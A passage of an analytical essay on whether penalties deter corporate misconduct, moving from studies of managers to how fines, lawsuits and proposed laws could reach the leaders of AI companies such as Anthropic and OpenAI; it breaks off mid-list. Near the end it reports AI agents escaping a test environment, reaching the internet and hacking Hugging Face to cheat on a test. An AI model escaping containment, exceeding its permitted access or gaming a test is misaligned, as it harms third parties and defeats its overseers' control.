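A bigger problem is that the manager faced the same personal fine in both versions. The experiment therefore shows only that threatening colleagues as well added little to a threat the manager already faced, at least among students playing for a few dollars. Outside the laboratory, a fine on a company usually costs the manager much less than a personal fine would, and the experiment didn't test what happens when little of the company's fine reaches the manager.

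### What managers say they would do

Surveys of working managers use more suitable participants, but the offences are imaginary. Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, gave 161 people short stories about a manager who breaks environmental law. Some worked for two large manufacturers, and the rest came from a mailing list of people who make environmental decisions. In one story the manager ignores an order from the Environmental Protection Agency, and in the other the manager releases toxic waste into a local waterway. Respondents rated the chance that they would do the same, and estimated how likely various consequences were and how severe each would be.

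In about 70% of the answers, the respondent said there was no chance they would offend. People who expected to be arrested or sued, and thought it would be serious, were less willing to offend. Each one-unit rise on the researchers' scale of legal consequences was associated with 43% lower odds of being willing to offend at all. The figure was 51% for informal consequences, such as losing a job or the respect of business associates if the firm found out but the authorities did not.

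Simpson and colleagues also asked about legal action against the company. When they analysed the two threats separately, the threat to the individual predicted people's answers better. But respondents who feared one also tended to fear the other, and when the researchers analysed both together, neither had a clear effect. This is the most direct comparison in the survey, and it favours personal penalties only slightly.

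Informal threats seemed to deter people less when they thought the offence would help their careers. Among people who saw no career benefit, the estimated chance of being willing to offend was 31% if they expected mild informal consequences and 6% if they expected severe ones. Among people who rated the career benefit at 5 out of 10, the chance was 47% with mild consequences and 30% with severe ones. The evidence for this difference is marginal, but the pattern fits the earlier cases in which managers earned rewards for meeting a schedule or a sales target.

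Smith, Simpson and Huang (2007), in *Why Managers Fail to do the Right Thing*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They gave 78 managers and business students stories about price-fixing, bribery and illegal emissions, and found that the threat of legal action did not directly make people less willing to offend. If anything, its direct effect was to make them slightly more willing. However, people who took the legal threat seriously also tended to think the offence was more wrong and to expect worse reactions from their employers, friends and families, and both beliefs were associated with less willingness to offend. With these indirect effects included, the legal threat did seem to deter.

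So the two surveys' findings conflict less than they appear to. In both, the law seems to work partly by affecting what people expect from those around them. But Smith and colleagues combined threats against the person and the company into one measure, so their result can't show which mattered more. They also assumed that legal threats shape people's moral judgements, but people may instead expect the law to punish whatever they already think is wrong.

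The surveys are generally weak evidence that expecting punishment changes people's decisions. Simpson and colleagues randomly varied some details of their stories, such as whether the company had fired an employee for a similar act, reprimanded them or done nothing. These details made no clear difference, and neither did hotlines or random audits. Each respondent's own estimate of the consequences did predict their answers, but the researchers could not assign those estimates at random. A conscientious person may refuse to pollute and also assume that polluters get caught, without the assumption causing the refusal. With only 161 respondents, the survey could also have missed a moderate effect of the details that were varied.

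People may also describe themselves as more honest than they are. Simpson and colleagues cite research that found a reasonable correlation between what people say they would do and what they do, but nobody in the survey had a late project or a bonus at stake.

### When the law changed what bankers could lose

A better test would be a change in the law that gave some managers more to lose than others in the same business. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) came close to this in *For Richer, for Poorer*, which studied bankers in nineteenth-century New England after new laws began to protect a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The protection covered only couples who married after the change, so two bankers with similar jobs and wealth could have very different amounts to lose.

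Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often, and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. Bankers who married later were probably younger and might have taken more risks anyway, but age alone would not explain why the effect was strongest among those with wealthy wives. This is good evidence that personal exposure changes decisions, although these bankers were liable for losses in general, not for proven misconduct.

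The United Kingdom increased bankers' personal exposure to penalties in 2016 with the Senior Managers Regime. Each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime's effect is difficult to isolate because it began at every bank at once, while banks were also adapting to stricter capital rules after the financial crisis.

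Punishing one company can also show managers at other companies what they have to lose. D'Acunto, Weber and Xie (2023), in *Punish One, Teach A Hundred*, studied Chinese state-owned companies after the authorities punished some of them for fraudulent loan guarantees (promises to repay another borrower's debt). State-owned companies in the same place or industry as the punished ones then cut their own guarantees more than other state-owned companies did, although all had the same information. The reaction was stronger where chief executives had more reason to worry about their careers.

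That pattern suggests that a penalty on one company can influence others when their managers feel personally at risk. But the companies may have given up legitimate guarantees as well as fraudulent ones, and officials may have privately warned those closest to the scandal.

### Why the chance of punishment matters more than its size

In Coffee's formula, doubling the chance of conviction deters as much as doubling the fine. Doubling a prison sentence, however, is unlikely to deter as much as doubling the chance of conviction. Suppose a manager sees a 1% chance of spending a year in prison and considers that year as bad as losing $1 million, mostly because it would end their career. The expected cost is $10,000. A second year would hurt less, since the career would already be over. If it were as bad as losing another $300,000, doubling the sentence would raise the expected cost to $13,000,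 while doubling the chance of conviction would raise it to $20,000. A sentence of any length would fail to deter a manager who sees no chance of conviction.

Van Rooij and Fine write in *How to Punish a Corporation* that research on street crime supports this reasoning. Raising the chance of punishment deters crime more than making punishment harsher does, but raising the chance may have no effect until it passes some threshold. Offenders also tend to underestimate their chance of being caught.

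The evidence from companies is much less clear. Van Rooij and Fine describe a review of 116 studies of corporate deterrence, led by Sally Simpson, which found no consistent effect of punishment on either individuals or companies. The results on the frequency of inspections were also mixed. Van Rooij and Fine suggest that inspections and prosecutions may have been too rare to reach the threshold, but the results would look the same if punishment made little difference at any realistic level. However, Simpson and colleagues cite a study which found that Coast Guard inspections reduced oil spills, and that the frequency of inspections mattered more than the severity of penalties.

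Managers seem to regard personal punishment as very harmful but not very likely. On a scale from 0 to 10, respondents in the 2007 survey rated the harm of being arrested at 9.5 and the chance of it at 3.9. For criminal charges against the company, they rated the harm at 8.4 and the chance at 4.7. Longer prison sentences could hardly make arrest seem much worse to them. If prosecutors could make arrest more likely, that might still change their decisions.

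### Finding someone to convict

In *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud*, Buell (2024) doubts that penalties on individuals could change decisions more than penalties on companies. He studied cases from three financial scandals: the sale of mortgage-backed securities around the 2008 crash, the manipulation of interest-rate benchmarks, and the manipulation of currency benchmarks. Nearly 60 criminal cases in the United States and Britain led to only 13 prison sentences.

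Buell calls this a very high failure rate because almost all federal criminal cases end in conviction. But he is comparing prison sentences with convictions, and courts often don't imprison offenders who plead guilty and cooperate. The comparison therefore exaggerates how often prosecutors failed, though 13 prison sentences is still very few for scandals of this size.

Buell thinks the main difficulty for prosecutors is proving intent. Selling a security you expect to collapse, for example, is not in itself fraud. The buyers were usually professional traders at other large institutions, and the sellers had no general duty to tell them everything they knew. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that a seller had lied, or persuade a court to recognise a new duty. Regulators who brought civil cases also struggled, although they needed much less proof. Many people blame a lack of effort or nerve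 among prosecutors, but Buell replies that prosecutors would hardly have spent more than a decade on their weakest cases while leaving easy ones alone.

Intent becomes harder to prove further up a company, partly because large organisations divide up knowledge. If one engineer knows that a valve sometimes sticks and another knows that people could die if it does, neither has knowingly endangered anyone. According to *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, most federal appeals courts address this by applying the *collective knowledge doctrine*, which attributes employees' combined knowledge to the company. Without the doctrine, a company could avoid guilt by making sure that no single employee knew too much.

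The Department of Justice now seems reluctant to use this doctrine. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) reports that Matthew Galeotti, a senior official there, does not want to hold companies liable for knowledge scattered among their staff, although he allows for exceptions. He would rather focus on misconduct by individuals. But scattered knowledge makes individuals hard to convict, so in some cases this policy could leave nobody criminally liable.

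The Senior Managers Regime offers a partial answer by settling in advance who is responsible for what. A regulator doesn't have to prove that a manager knew about a particular problem, only that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to find such problems. This standard suits fines and industry bans better than prison, which Purdue's executives avoided in 2007 because nobody had proved what they knew.

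### Scapegoats and silence

Prosecutors often have to begin with junior employees, because their actions and knowledge are easier to prove. According to Buell, judges and juries sympathise with the argument that these employees were only doing their jobs, or were scapegoats for their managers. Boeing's former chief technical pilot used that defence, and a jury acquitted him. Buell notes that some scholars think such visible failures could deter less than bringing no case at all.

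A conviction can also fail to deter managers. If junior staff go to prison while the managers who set their targets keep their jobs, those managers may conclude they are safe as long as someone below them signs the documents.

Personal liability could also make people hide problems. An engineer who reports a hazard creates evidence that they knew about it, and so does a manager who asks for details. If the law punishes people for what they knew, both may be safer if they write nothing down. This matters most for accidents like the Macondo blowout, which better communication might have prevented. The deleted documents at Volkswagen show that people do hide evidence, although the employees there were protecting themselves after an offence.

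The law can reduce this danger by making silence riskier than reporting. It could protect people who report a hazard promptly, even if they helped to cause it, and punish those who conceal one. A manager who must show that they took reasonable steps also has a reason to ask questions and keep records, though some of those records will exist mainly to protect the manager.

Strict liability for individuals might drive careful people out of dangerous work. People who take a risk seriously are the most likely to refuse a job in which they could go to prison for it, which leaves the job to people who are overconfident or don't care. Higher pay could attract some careful people back, but it would help more to punish only managers who fell well below a reasonable standard, so that careful ones had little to fear.

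Companies can offset a financial penalty on an individual by paying it through indemnification or insurance. They can't take over a prison sentence, and a ban from the industry is harder to offset than a fine.

### The case for punishing companies as well

*Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* (2025) proposes replacing corporate criminal liability with liability for individuals, partly on the ground that punishing a corporation fails to deter.

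Arlen and Kornhauser argue on ProMarket, a website published by the University of Chicago's business school, that this would be a mistake. They reject the assumption that people decide whether to break the law by calculating costs and benefits. Most people want to think of themselves as decent, so the law can influence them by showing that society condemns an act. But people make most ethical decisions quickly and intuitively, and they are good at justifying choices that benefit them.

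Employers can supply those reasons. A company can teach its staff that rules are obstacles, keep them too busy to think and leave high performers unpunished when they break the law. It can encourage employees to see misconduct as loyalty to teammates they know, while the victims are strangers. It can also give decisions to groups, and people feel less guilt about harm when they share responsibility for it. Arlen and Kornhauser conclude that the state must make misconduct unprofitable for the company, because otherwise it has no reason to stop doing these things.

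Like Coffee, they also expect a company facing a large penalty to help prosecutors find the people responsible, provided that reporting the offence substantially reduces its penalty. On this view, penalties on companies make penalties on individuals likely enough to deter. The BP and Boeing cases suggest some caution, since both companies gave accounts that blamed relatively junior people.

Huo and Sooy's experiment is a problem for the argument about condemnation. Arlen and Kornhauser worry that loyalty to colleagues helps people excuse misconduct. In the experiment, putting a colleague at risk of a fine seems to have strengthened that loyalty and drawn attention away from the investor the rule protected. A penalty meant to make a company's staff think about victims could therefore encourage them to protect one another instead.

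A penalty's effect may depend on whether it includes a finding of fault. In a separate experiment by Sooy, described in Ivey Business School's *How the Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance*, managers complied more when they faced a weak fine with a finding of fault than a strong fine without one. Yet about 90% of the SEC's settlements between 2012 and 2014 involved no finding of fault. If Sooy's result holds outside the laboratory, regulators have been giving up one of the more effective parts of a penalty to settle cases.

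Condemnation also can't influence people who don't hear about it, and van Rooij and Fine report that corporate offenders are often unaware of even major enforcement cases. Buell (2022), in *A Restatement of Corporate Criminal Liability's Theory and Research Agenda*, argues that damage to reputation is the best justification for convicting companies, but accepts that researchers still need to establish how it works and whose opinion matters. In the two surveys, the opinions that seemed to matter were those of people close to the manager, such as colleagues, friends and family.

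## Would a penalty on an AI company reach the people who decide its safety effort?

A company that develops advanced AI decides how long to test each new model, which safeguards to add and when to release it. Its *safety effort* is the time, money and computing power it spends, and the delay it accepts, to lower the risk of harm. The people who make these decisions seem more senior than the well site leaders at BP or the engineers at Volkswagen, and some of them own billions of dollars' worth of shares, so a penalty should reach them more easily. But the leading AI companies have become so valuable that even a billion-dollar penalty makes little difference to their owners' wealth.

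### Who decides when a model is ready

The most detailed account of a release decision comes from people suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They include the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, allegedly after the chatbot encouraged him. According to their allegations, summarised in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by one day, which squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. The plaintiffs also allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behaviour. One complaint alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a safety board it shared with OpenAI, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

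OpenAI replied in the Raine case that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. But if the plaintiffs are right, the decision was very different from the ones at Macondo, because the warning reached the person at the top, who had the authority to delay the launch and chose not to.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes who controls it in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on the board, which his sister Daniela chairs. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Amodeis and five other founders jointly control one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz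 (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Anthropic is also a *public benefit corporation*. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. They can therefore accept a delay for safety without having to show that the delay will make money.

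This structure weakens one of the ways a penalty could reach Anthropic's leaders. Shareholders who lost money because of a fine could not vote out the board, since they don't elect most of the directors and the founders can outvote them on the rest. The founders' special share has no economic rights, so a fall in the share price would not reduce their control. The trustees could replace directors after a safety failure, but they would lose no money from a fine, so it would matter to them mainly as a sign that something had gone wrong.

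### What AI companies may have to pay

In the United States, the main threat to an AI company that neglects safety is a lawsuit from someone its product has harmed. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A developer that fails to take this care is *negligent* and may have to pay damages. Under *strict liability*, a developer would have to pay even if it had been careful.

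By August 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and danger to the public, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. State attorneys general have since also sued it, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its developers. Without strict liability, most plaintiffs will have to prove that the company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard because the industry has few settled standards of care.

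California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to adopt safety protocols against catastrophic harm. California's definition of such harm includes theft or a cyberattack committed by a model without meaningful human oversight. Regulators in the European Union can already fine companies that fail to disclose certain uses of AI or to label AI-generated content. A separate EU directive, due to take effect in December 2026, will make it easier for people to claim compensation for defective AI software.

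Few of these cases threaten an executive personally. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI criticise Altman's own decisions, but the clearest personal claim is about copyright. Music publishers are seeking $3 billion from Anthropic (Law360, *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*) and have also sued its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In August 2026 he asked the court to dismiss a claim that he was directly liable for downloading pirated works (PayAuthors, *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting*, 2026). A judge has dismissed the publishers' claims over song lyrics against both Amodei and the company, but the publishers may amend their complaint (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

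### The pirated books

Anthropic has already had to pay for a decision made by its founders. According to the federal court's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a case brought by authors, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated, in January or February 2021, within weeks of the company's founding. In June he downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis, a pirate library. The judge wrote that Anthropic could have bought books but preferred to steal them, to avoid what Amodei had called a "legal/practice/business slog". That remark shows that Amodei wanted to avoid lengthy negotiations, but not that he told Mann to use pirate libraries.

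The decision involved a similar choice between a fast, cheap option and a slow, careful one, though it had nothing to do with safety. The case also lacks several of the problems in the earlier ones, because the authors discovered the offence, the company agreed to pay, and some of its leaders made the decision.

The court gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Anthropic paid the first $450 million on 19 August. That was about five and a half years after the first download. The second payment is due by September 2027.

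Anthropic's value has risen much faster than the payments have come due. In March 2025, a few months before the court's ruling, investors valued the company at $61.5 billion, so the settlement would have been about 2.4% of its value. *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that the valuation had reached $965 billion by June 2026. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put it at about $1.1 trillion after the company's shares began trading in November, which makes the settlement about 0.14% of its value.

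Whether Anthropic gained from pirating books depends on whether we count only the money it saved or also the time. At a hypothetical price of $10 a copy, five million books would have cost $50 million, so the settlement was 30 times what the company saved by not buying them. But buying the books would also have taken time, which a young company competing with larger rivals may have valued more than the money. If the head start accounts for at least 1/700 of Anthropic's current value, the company gained more than it paid, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

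Most of the cost fell on people who had no part in the decision. Amazon and Google own shares worth about $316 billion, or 29% of the company, so based on current holdings they bear about $430 million of the settlement. Each of the seven founders who control the company bears about $27 million through a slight drop in the value of their shares. There is no sign that anyone paid with their own money.

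Mann's career doesn't seem to have suffered either. He helps lead Anthropic Labs, the company's experimental arm, and a spokesperson said his role had not changed (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). He is not in the group that controls the special share, but nothing links this to the downloads. Amodei was already saying in 2024, before the ruling, that Anthropic had seven founders.

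It is too early to say whether the settlement changed the company's conduct. *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) notes that Anthropic still defends how it acquires and uses its data, while warning investors that it could be liable. A company with other copyright cases pending would probably write much the same even if it had changed its practices.

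### A founder with $20 billion at stake

Each of Anthropic's seven controlling founders owns about 1.8% of the company, 180 times the stake of the invented manager in the earlier example who could ignore a $2 billion fine. The table shows what various company losses would cost one founder, assuming the company's value falls by exactly the amount it loses.

| Event | Loss to Anthropic | Loss to one founder |
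|---|---|---|
| Settlement over pirated books | $1.5 billion | $27 million |
| Paying everything the music publishers want | $3 billion | $55 million |
| Fall in the share price on 20 November 2026 | About $155 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Complete ruin of the company | $1.1 trillion | $20 billion |

A loss of $27 million is about a hundredth of what these founders lost on their second day as owners of a public company. Each had also just sold about $280 million of shares. A later fine on Anthropic can't reach that money, just as a fine on Purdue couldn't reach the profits the Sacklers had already withdrawn.

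The larger problem is that the founders' shares expose them to the company's gains as much as to its losses. Suppose an extra month of safety testing would let a rival launch first and reduce Anthropic's value by 1%, or $11 billion. The delay would cost each founder $200 million. If skipping the tests creates a 5% chance of a $10 billion penalty, the expected loss is $500 million for the company and $9 million for each founder. Under Coffee's formula, the penalty would have to exceed $220 billion to make the tests financially worthwhile. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public, according to Mowshowitz.

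So although the deterrence trap seemed less important for very large companies, it may matter for AI developers because they gain so much from moving quickly. The 1% in this example is a guess, and a month's delay may often cost much less. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and that it doesn't intend to slow down on its own. Leaders who believe this will expect to lose a lot from a delay.

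The founders have a much stronger reason to avoid a disaster that would destroy the company. If skipping the tests added a 1% chance of ruin, each founder's expected loss would be $200 million, enough to cancel the gain from launching early. The incentive works only if the founders believe the risk is real, which the people who misjudged the well at Macondo did not.

Anthropic's seven founders have all pledged to give away 80% of their shares. If they think of those shares as gone, each has about $4 billion at stake and lost about $5 million to the settlement. But the pledge shrinks their gain from an early launch in the same proportion as their loss from a penalty, so it doesn't make safety more attractive financially. It might make other motives matter more, such as wanting to be remembered as careful. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua,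 2026) reports that Anthropic describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, so the founders can change their minds.

Thousands of less senior employees also own shares, presumably including some who test the models. A hypothetical engineer with $5 million in shares would have lost about $7,000 to the book settlement, but would gain $50,000 if an early launch raised the share price by 1%.

A personal fine would have to be enormous to hurt a founder with $20 billion. Anthropic is a Delaware company, so it could often reimburse the founder or have insurance pay. If insurers excluded harm caused by AI from directors' and officers' policies, the founders would have less protection, but they are rich enough not to need it. The threat of prison or of losing their position probably matters much more to them than any fine.

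At OpenAI, too, the effect of a penalty depends on how much of the company its leaders own. An executive with few shares would lose little from a fine and gain little from a higher share price, but might still rush a launch to beat a competitor for reasons other than personal wealth.

### Harm that no company could pay for

The worst accidents could cost more than an AI company owns. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer can choose between three safety programmes to reduce a 2% risk of a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. The last three columns of the table add the cost of each programme to the expected loss, first for society as a whole and then for developers with $5 billion and $50 billion in assets. The figures are based on strict liability, so the developer always has to pay, but it can't lose more than it has.

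| Safety programme | Cost | Risk | Total cost to society | Total cost to a $5 billion developer | Total cost to a $50 billion developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million | $1,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million | $510 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million | $300 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $250 million |

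The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the basic one is best for the $5 billion developer. The developer can't lose more than $5 billion, so it ignores the other $195 billion of damage.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law works better in such cases, because a developer that takes more precautions has a better chance of persuading a jury that it was careful. That would give the $5 billion developer a reason to consider the better programmes, but on these figures the reason is too weak. The comprehensive programme costs $200 million, twice what the developer expects to lose if it takes no precautions, so it would not be worth buying even if it guaranteed that the developer would escape liability. The advanced programme would be worth choosing over the basic one only if it gave the developer at least a 60% chance of escaping liability.

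The developer's size matters more in this example than the choice between negligence and strict liability. A developer with more than about $38 billion would choose the comprehensive programme even under strict liability. On that basis, Anthropic's growth should make it more careful about a $200 billion accident, although it has also made a $1.5 billion settlement almost irrelevant.

In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, one way of releasing a model creates a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and a more profitable way creates a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Either disaster would ruin a developer worth less than $1 trillion, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. A company valued at $1.1 trillion would have much the same problem, because its shares would collapse after such a disaster before it could sell them to compensate anyone.

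Liability can also make a company in trouble more reckless. If a developer has already caused more damage than it can pay for, and the courts will take years to decide the case, it may gamble on a risky new model that could earn enough to save it, since another disaster would not increase what it ends up paying. Ramakrishnan adds that officers and directors stand to lose money, reputation and power if the company becomes insolvent, and so might gamble even if they expected the government to rescue it. The penalty would then affect the people who decide the company's safety effort, but too late to make them careful.

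### Danger that outsiders can't see

Anyone with portable equipment could measure a Volkswagen's exhaust emissions. Researchers can test an AI model once it is public, but they can't see how long the developer tested it, what the developer chose not to test, or how the company uses more dangerous models internally. Ramakrishnan points out that many of the leading independent testers used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them. They also need the companies' permission to examine unreleased models, which gives them a reason not to antagonize the companies.

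The threat of lawsuits could make AI developers look less hard for dangers in their systems, because a jury may award punitive damages, on top of compensation, against a company whose records prove it knew of the danger. Makers of toxic chemicals and other dangerous products have long had the same incentive, but regulators often require them to test their products. Ramakrishnan considers the problem more serious for AI, because the public depends on developers to discover risks that few others have the expertise or access to study.

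The need to prove who caused the harm can favour a riskier way of releasing a model. If a developer runs the model on its own computers, its logs may contain evidence that a criminal used it to plan a cyberattack. If the developer instead publishes the model for anyone to download, it can't cut off the criminal's access, but it is less likely to have to pay because the victims might never find out which model the criminal used.

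Ramakrishnan doesn't measure how much liability discourages testing, and the lawsuits against OpenAI suggest that it can also encourage it. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relied on its safety tests and their published results. A developer that had tested nothing would have had no such defence. The fear of lawsuits may therefore encourage companies to run routine tests that they expect to pass, while discouraging open-ended searches for dangers nobody has thought of. Those searches are probably more valuable than routine tests for poorly understood risks, such as a model evading human control.

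AI may also cause harm through behaviour that nobody at the company intended or foresaw. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, argues that this makes it hard to apply laws under which a company is liable only if some person there did wrong. But he considers cases where neither a person nor a company is to blame "possible but likely rare", because harm usually results from a failure in design, training, testing, warning or supervision. He sees two gaps: unforeseeable harm that occurs although everyone took reasonable care, and offences that require an intention or knowledge that nobody had.

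It may still be impossible to trace a testing failure to any one person, although American courts that apply the collective knowledge doctrine could hold the company responsible. Petrin suggests that AI may eventually lead the law to focus on companies and their systems, with managers' personal fault playing only a marginal part. That would make it easier to compensate victims, but it would leave companies to discipline individuals, and BP, Purdue and Boeing often did this badly or blamed someone junior.

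### How lawsuits could still improve safety

A penalty can influence a company's decisions without bankrupting its founder. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts usually treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If several developers adopt a new safeguard, any developer that leaves it out becomes easier to sue. This gives the company's lawyers an argument for the safeguard, and Ramakrishnan thinks its leaders take such arguments seriously. He argues that the lawyers would have less influence under strict liability, because following best practice would no longer help the company in court.

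Lawsuits also reveal information. The public knows about the alleged one-week evaluation of GPT-4o largely because plaintiffs had a reason to investigate it and put it in their complaints. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the damage a lawsuit does to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it has to pay. That may be especially true of AI developers, which can afford large payments but rely on the trust of customers, governments and the researchers they hope to hire. Calo told Axios that negligence law has already pushed companies towards stronger testing and controls in computer security.

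The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law can't deal with the most basic decision, to release a dangerous model at all, because courts ask whether a company neglected some reasonable precaution, and for unpredictable behaviour there may not have been one. He therefore favours strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a serious risk that nobody knows how to reduce can itself be negligent. A jury would be unlikely to sympathise with a developer that said it had released a dangerous model because it couldn't make it safe. Ramakrishnan found no case over a model's dangerous behaviour in which a developer had tried that defence. The developers had all said that they took reasonable precautions.

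Much of this is still a prediction about how courts and companies will behave. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, most viable claims settle before a judgment and the rest can take years or even decades, so the courts may be slow to define what reasonable care requires of an AI developer. They add that the prospect of a long, expensive lawsuit can itself make companies more careful.

In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that they are emerging, and that liability after harm occurs can't be the main protection against them.

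## What would make the costs reach decision-makers at AI companies?

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Hugging Face did not sue. It depends on the wider AI industry and had good commercial reasons to repair the damage with OpenAI instead, according to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026). No criminal offence clearly applied either, because the agents did the hacking and the law requires a human with a guilty mind.

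If a company pays no penalty, no cost can reach its executives. Some proposals would therefore make AI companies easier to punish, while others would pass more of the punishment on to their executives.

### Stricter liability for the company

The law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing frontier AI (the most advanced models) to keeping wild animals, whose owners must pay for any harm the animals cause, however careful the owners were. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on AI risk, applies this rule only to catastrophes, which it defines as events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that its AI had acted on its own.

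Strict liability would help victims who can't prove carelessness because the company holds the evidence. The model bill would probably not have helped Hugging Face, whose losses seem to have been far below the threshold. The draft SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress released in early December 2026, goes further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Law360 reported that another House draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

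Ramakrishnan objects that under strict liability, following best practice would no longer help a company in court. A reader commenting on the blog post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* gives a good reply. Under strict liability, a developer has to pay whether or not it knew of a danger, so it loses nothing by looking for one. That matters a lot in AI, where nobody yet agrees on what careful testing involves.

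Strict liability still can't make a company pay more than it owns. Weil proposes letting juries award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that the company pays while it is able to. The Hugging Face breach might count as such an accident, but a jury could award damages only if someone brought a case.

Ordinary fines are often too small to matter to companies of this size. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, caps fines for breaking its transparency rules at $1 million per violation per day. If launching a month early is worth $11 billion, as in the earlier guess about Anthropic, the fine for one violation lasting the whole month would be less than 0.3% of the gain.

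### A crime that nobody intended

Slabe proposes a new offence that wouldn't require anyone to have intended harm. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold, and that the company developed and deployed it, even if only internally. The company would escape conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe borrows this structure from a British law under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud, unless the organisation can show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

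In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have had to publicly defend the security of its test environment. The company would bear the burden of proof because it has the evidence.

The law scholar Mihailis Diamantis would instead treat an AI system as if it were an employee, so that its acts count as the company's. Slabe objects that the company's precautions would then be irrelevant to its guilt, and that courts would have to infer a state of mind from patterns in the AI's behaviour. The blog post on no-fault liability makes a proposal similar to Diamantis's. One reader replied that if a dog bites someone, the owner should pay the medical bills, but it would be "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. Slabe's offence avoids this problem because the company answers for its own failure to take precautions.

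Slabe expects a conviction to affect officers' careers and reputations, but Garrett and colleagues found only a modest rise in chief executive departures. Slabe also accepts that such offences rarely produce convictions and hopes they will change industry practice anyway. That is optimistic, since a remote chance of punishment seems to deter people very little. The defence may do more good than the threat of conviction, because a company can use it only if it took precautions and documented them before anything went wrong.

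The offence applies only to companies, though a legislature could extend it to senior managers. Slabe, as a policy adviser in Australia, led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences that carry up to 25 years in prison for officers whose negligence causes a death. Such a law can punish people who meant no harm, but prosecutors still have to choose the right defendant, and after the Deepwater Horizon blowout they charged the two men on the rig.

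The July FRONTIER Act provides for prison sentences for individuals in one situation. If the Commerce Secretary finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, they can order the developer to stop using or developing it. Anyone who wilfully breaks the order, or directs someone else to, faces up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors could charge a chief executive without tracing any harm back to them. But the penalty applies only after the government has recognised the danger and issued an order, so it would not make an executive more careful before then.

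### Whether to delay a release by a month

In an invented example, a company worth $500 billion has one month of safety tests left on an otherwise finished model. Releasing the model now would add $1 billion to the company's value. The executive in charge owns 0.01% of the shares and would receive a $1 million bonus for releasing it on time. Skipping the tests would therefore earn the executive $1.1 million, but it would also add 2 percentage points to the chance of a serious incident.

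Consider three ways to discourage the executive from skipping the tests:

- **A company fine.** The company pays $10 billion after an incident, which reduces the value of the executive's shares by $1 million.
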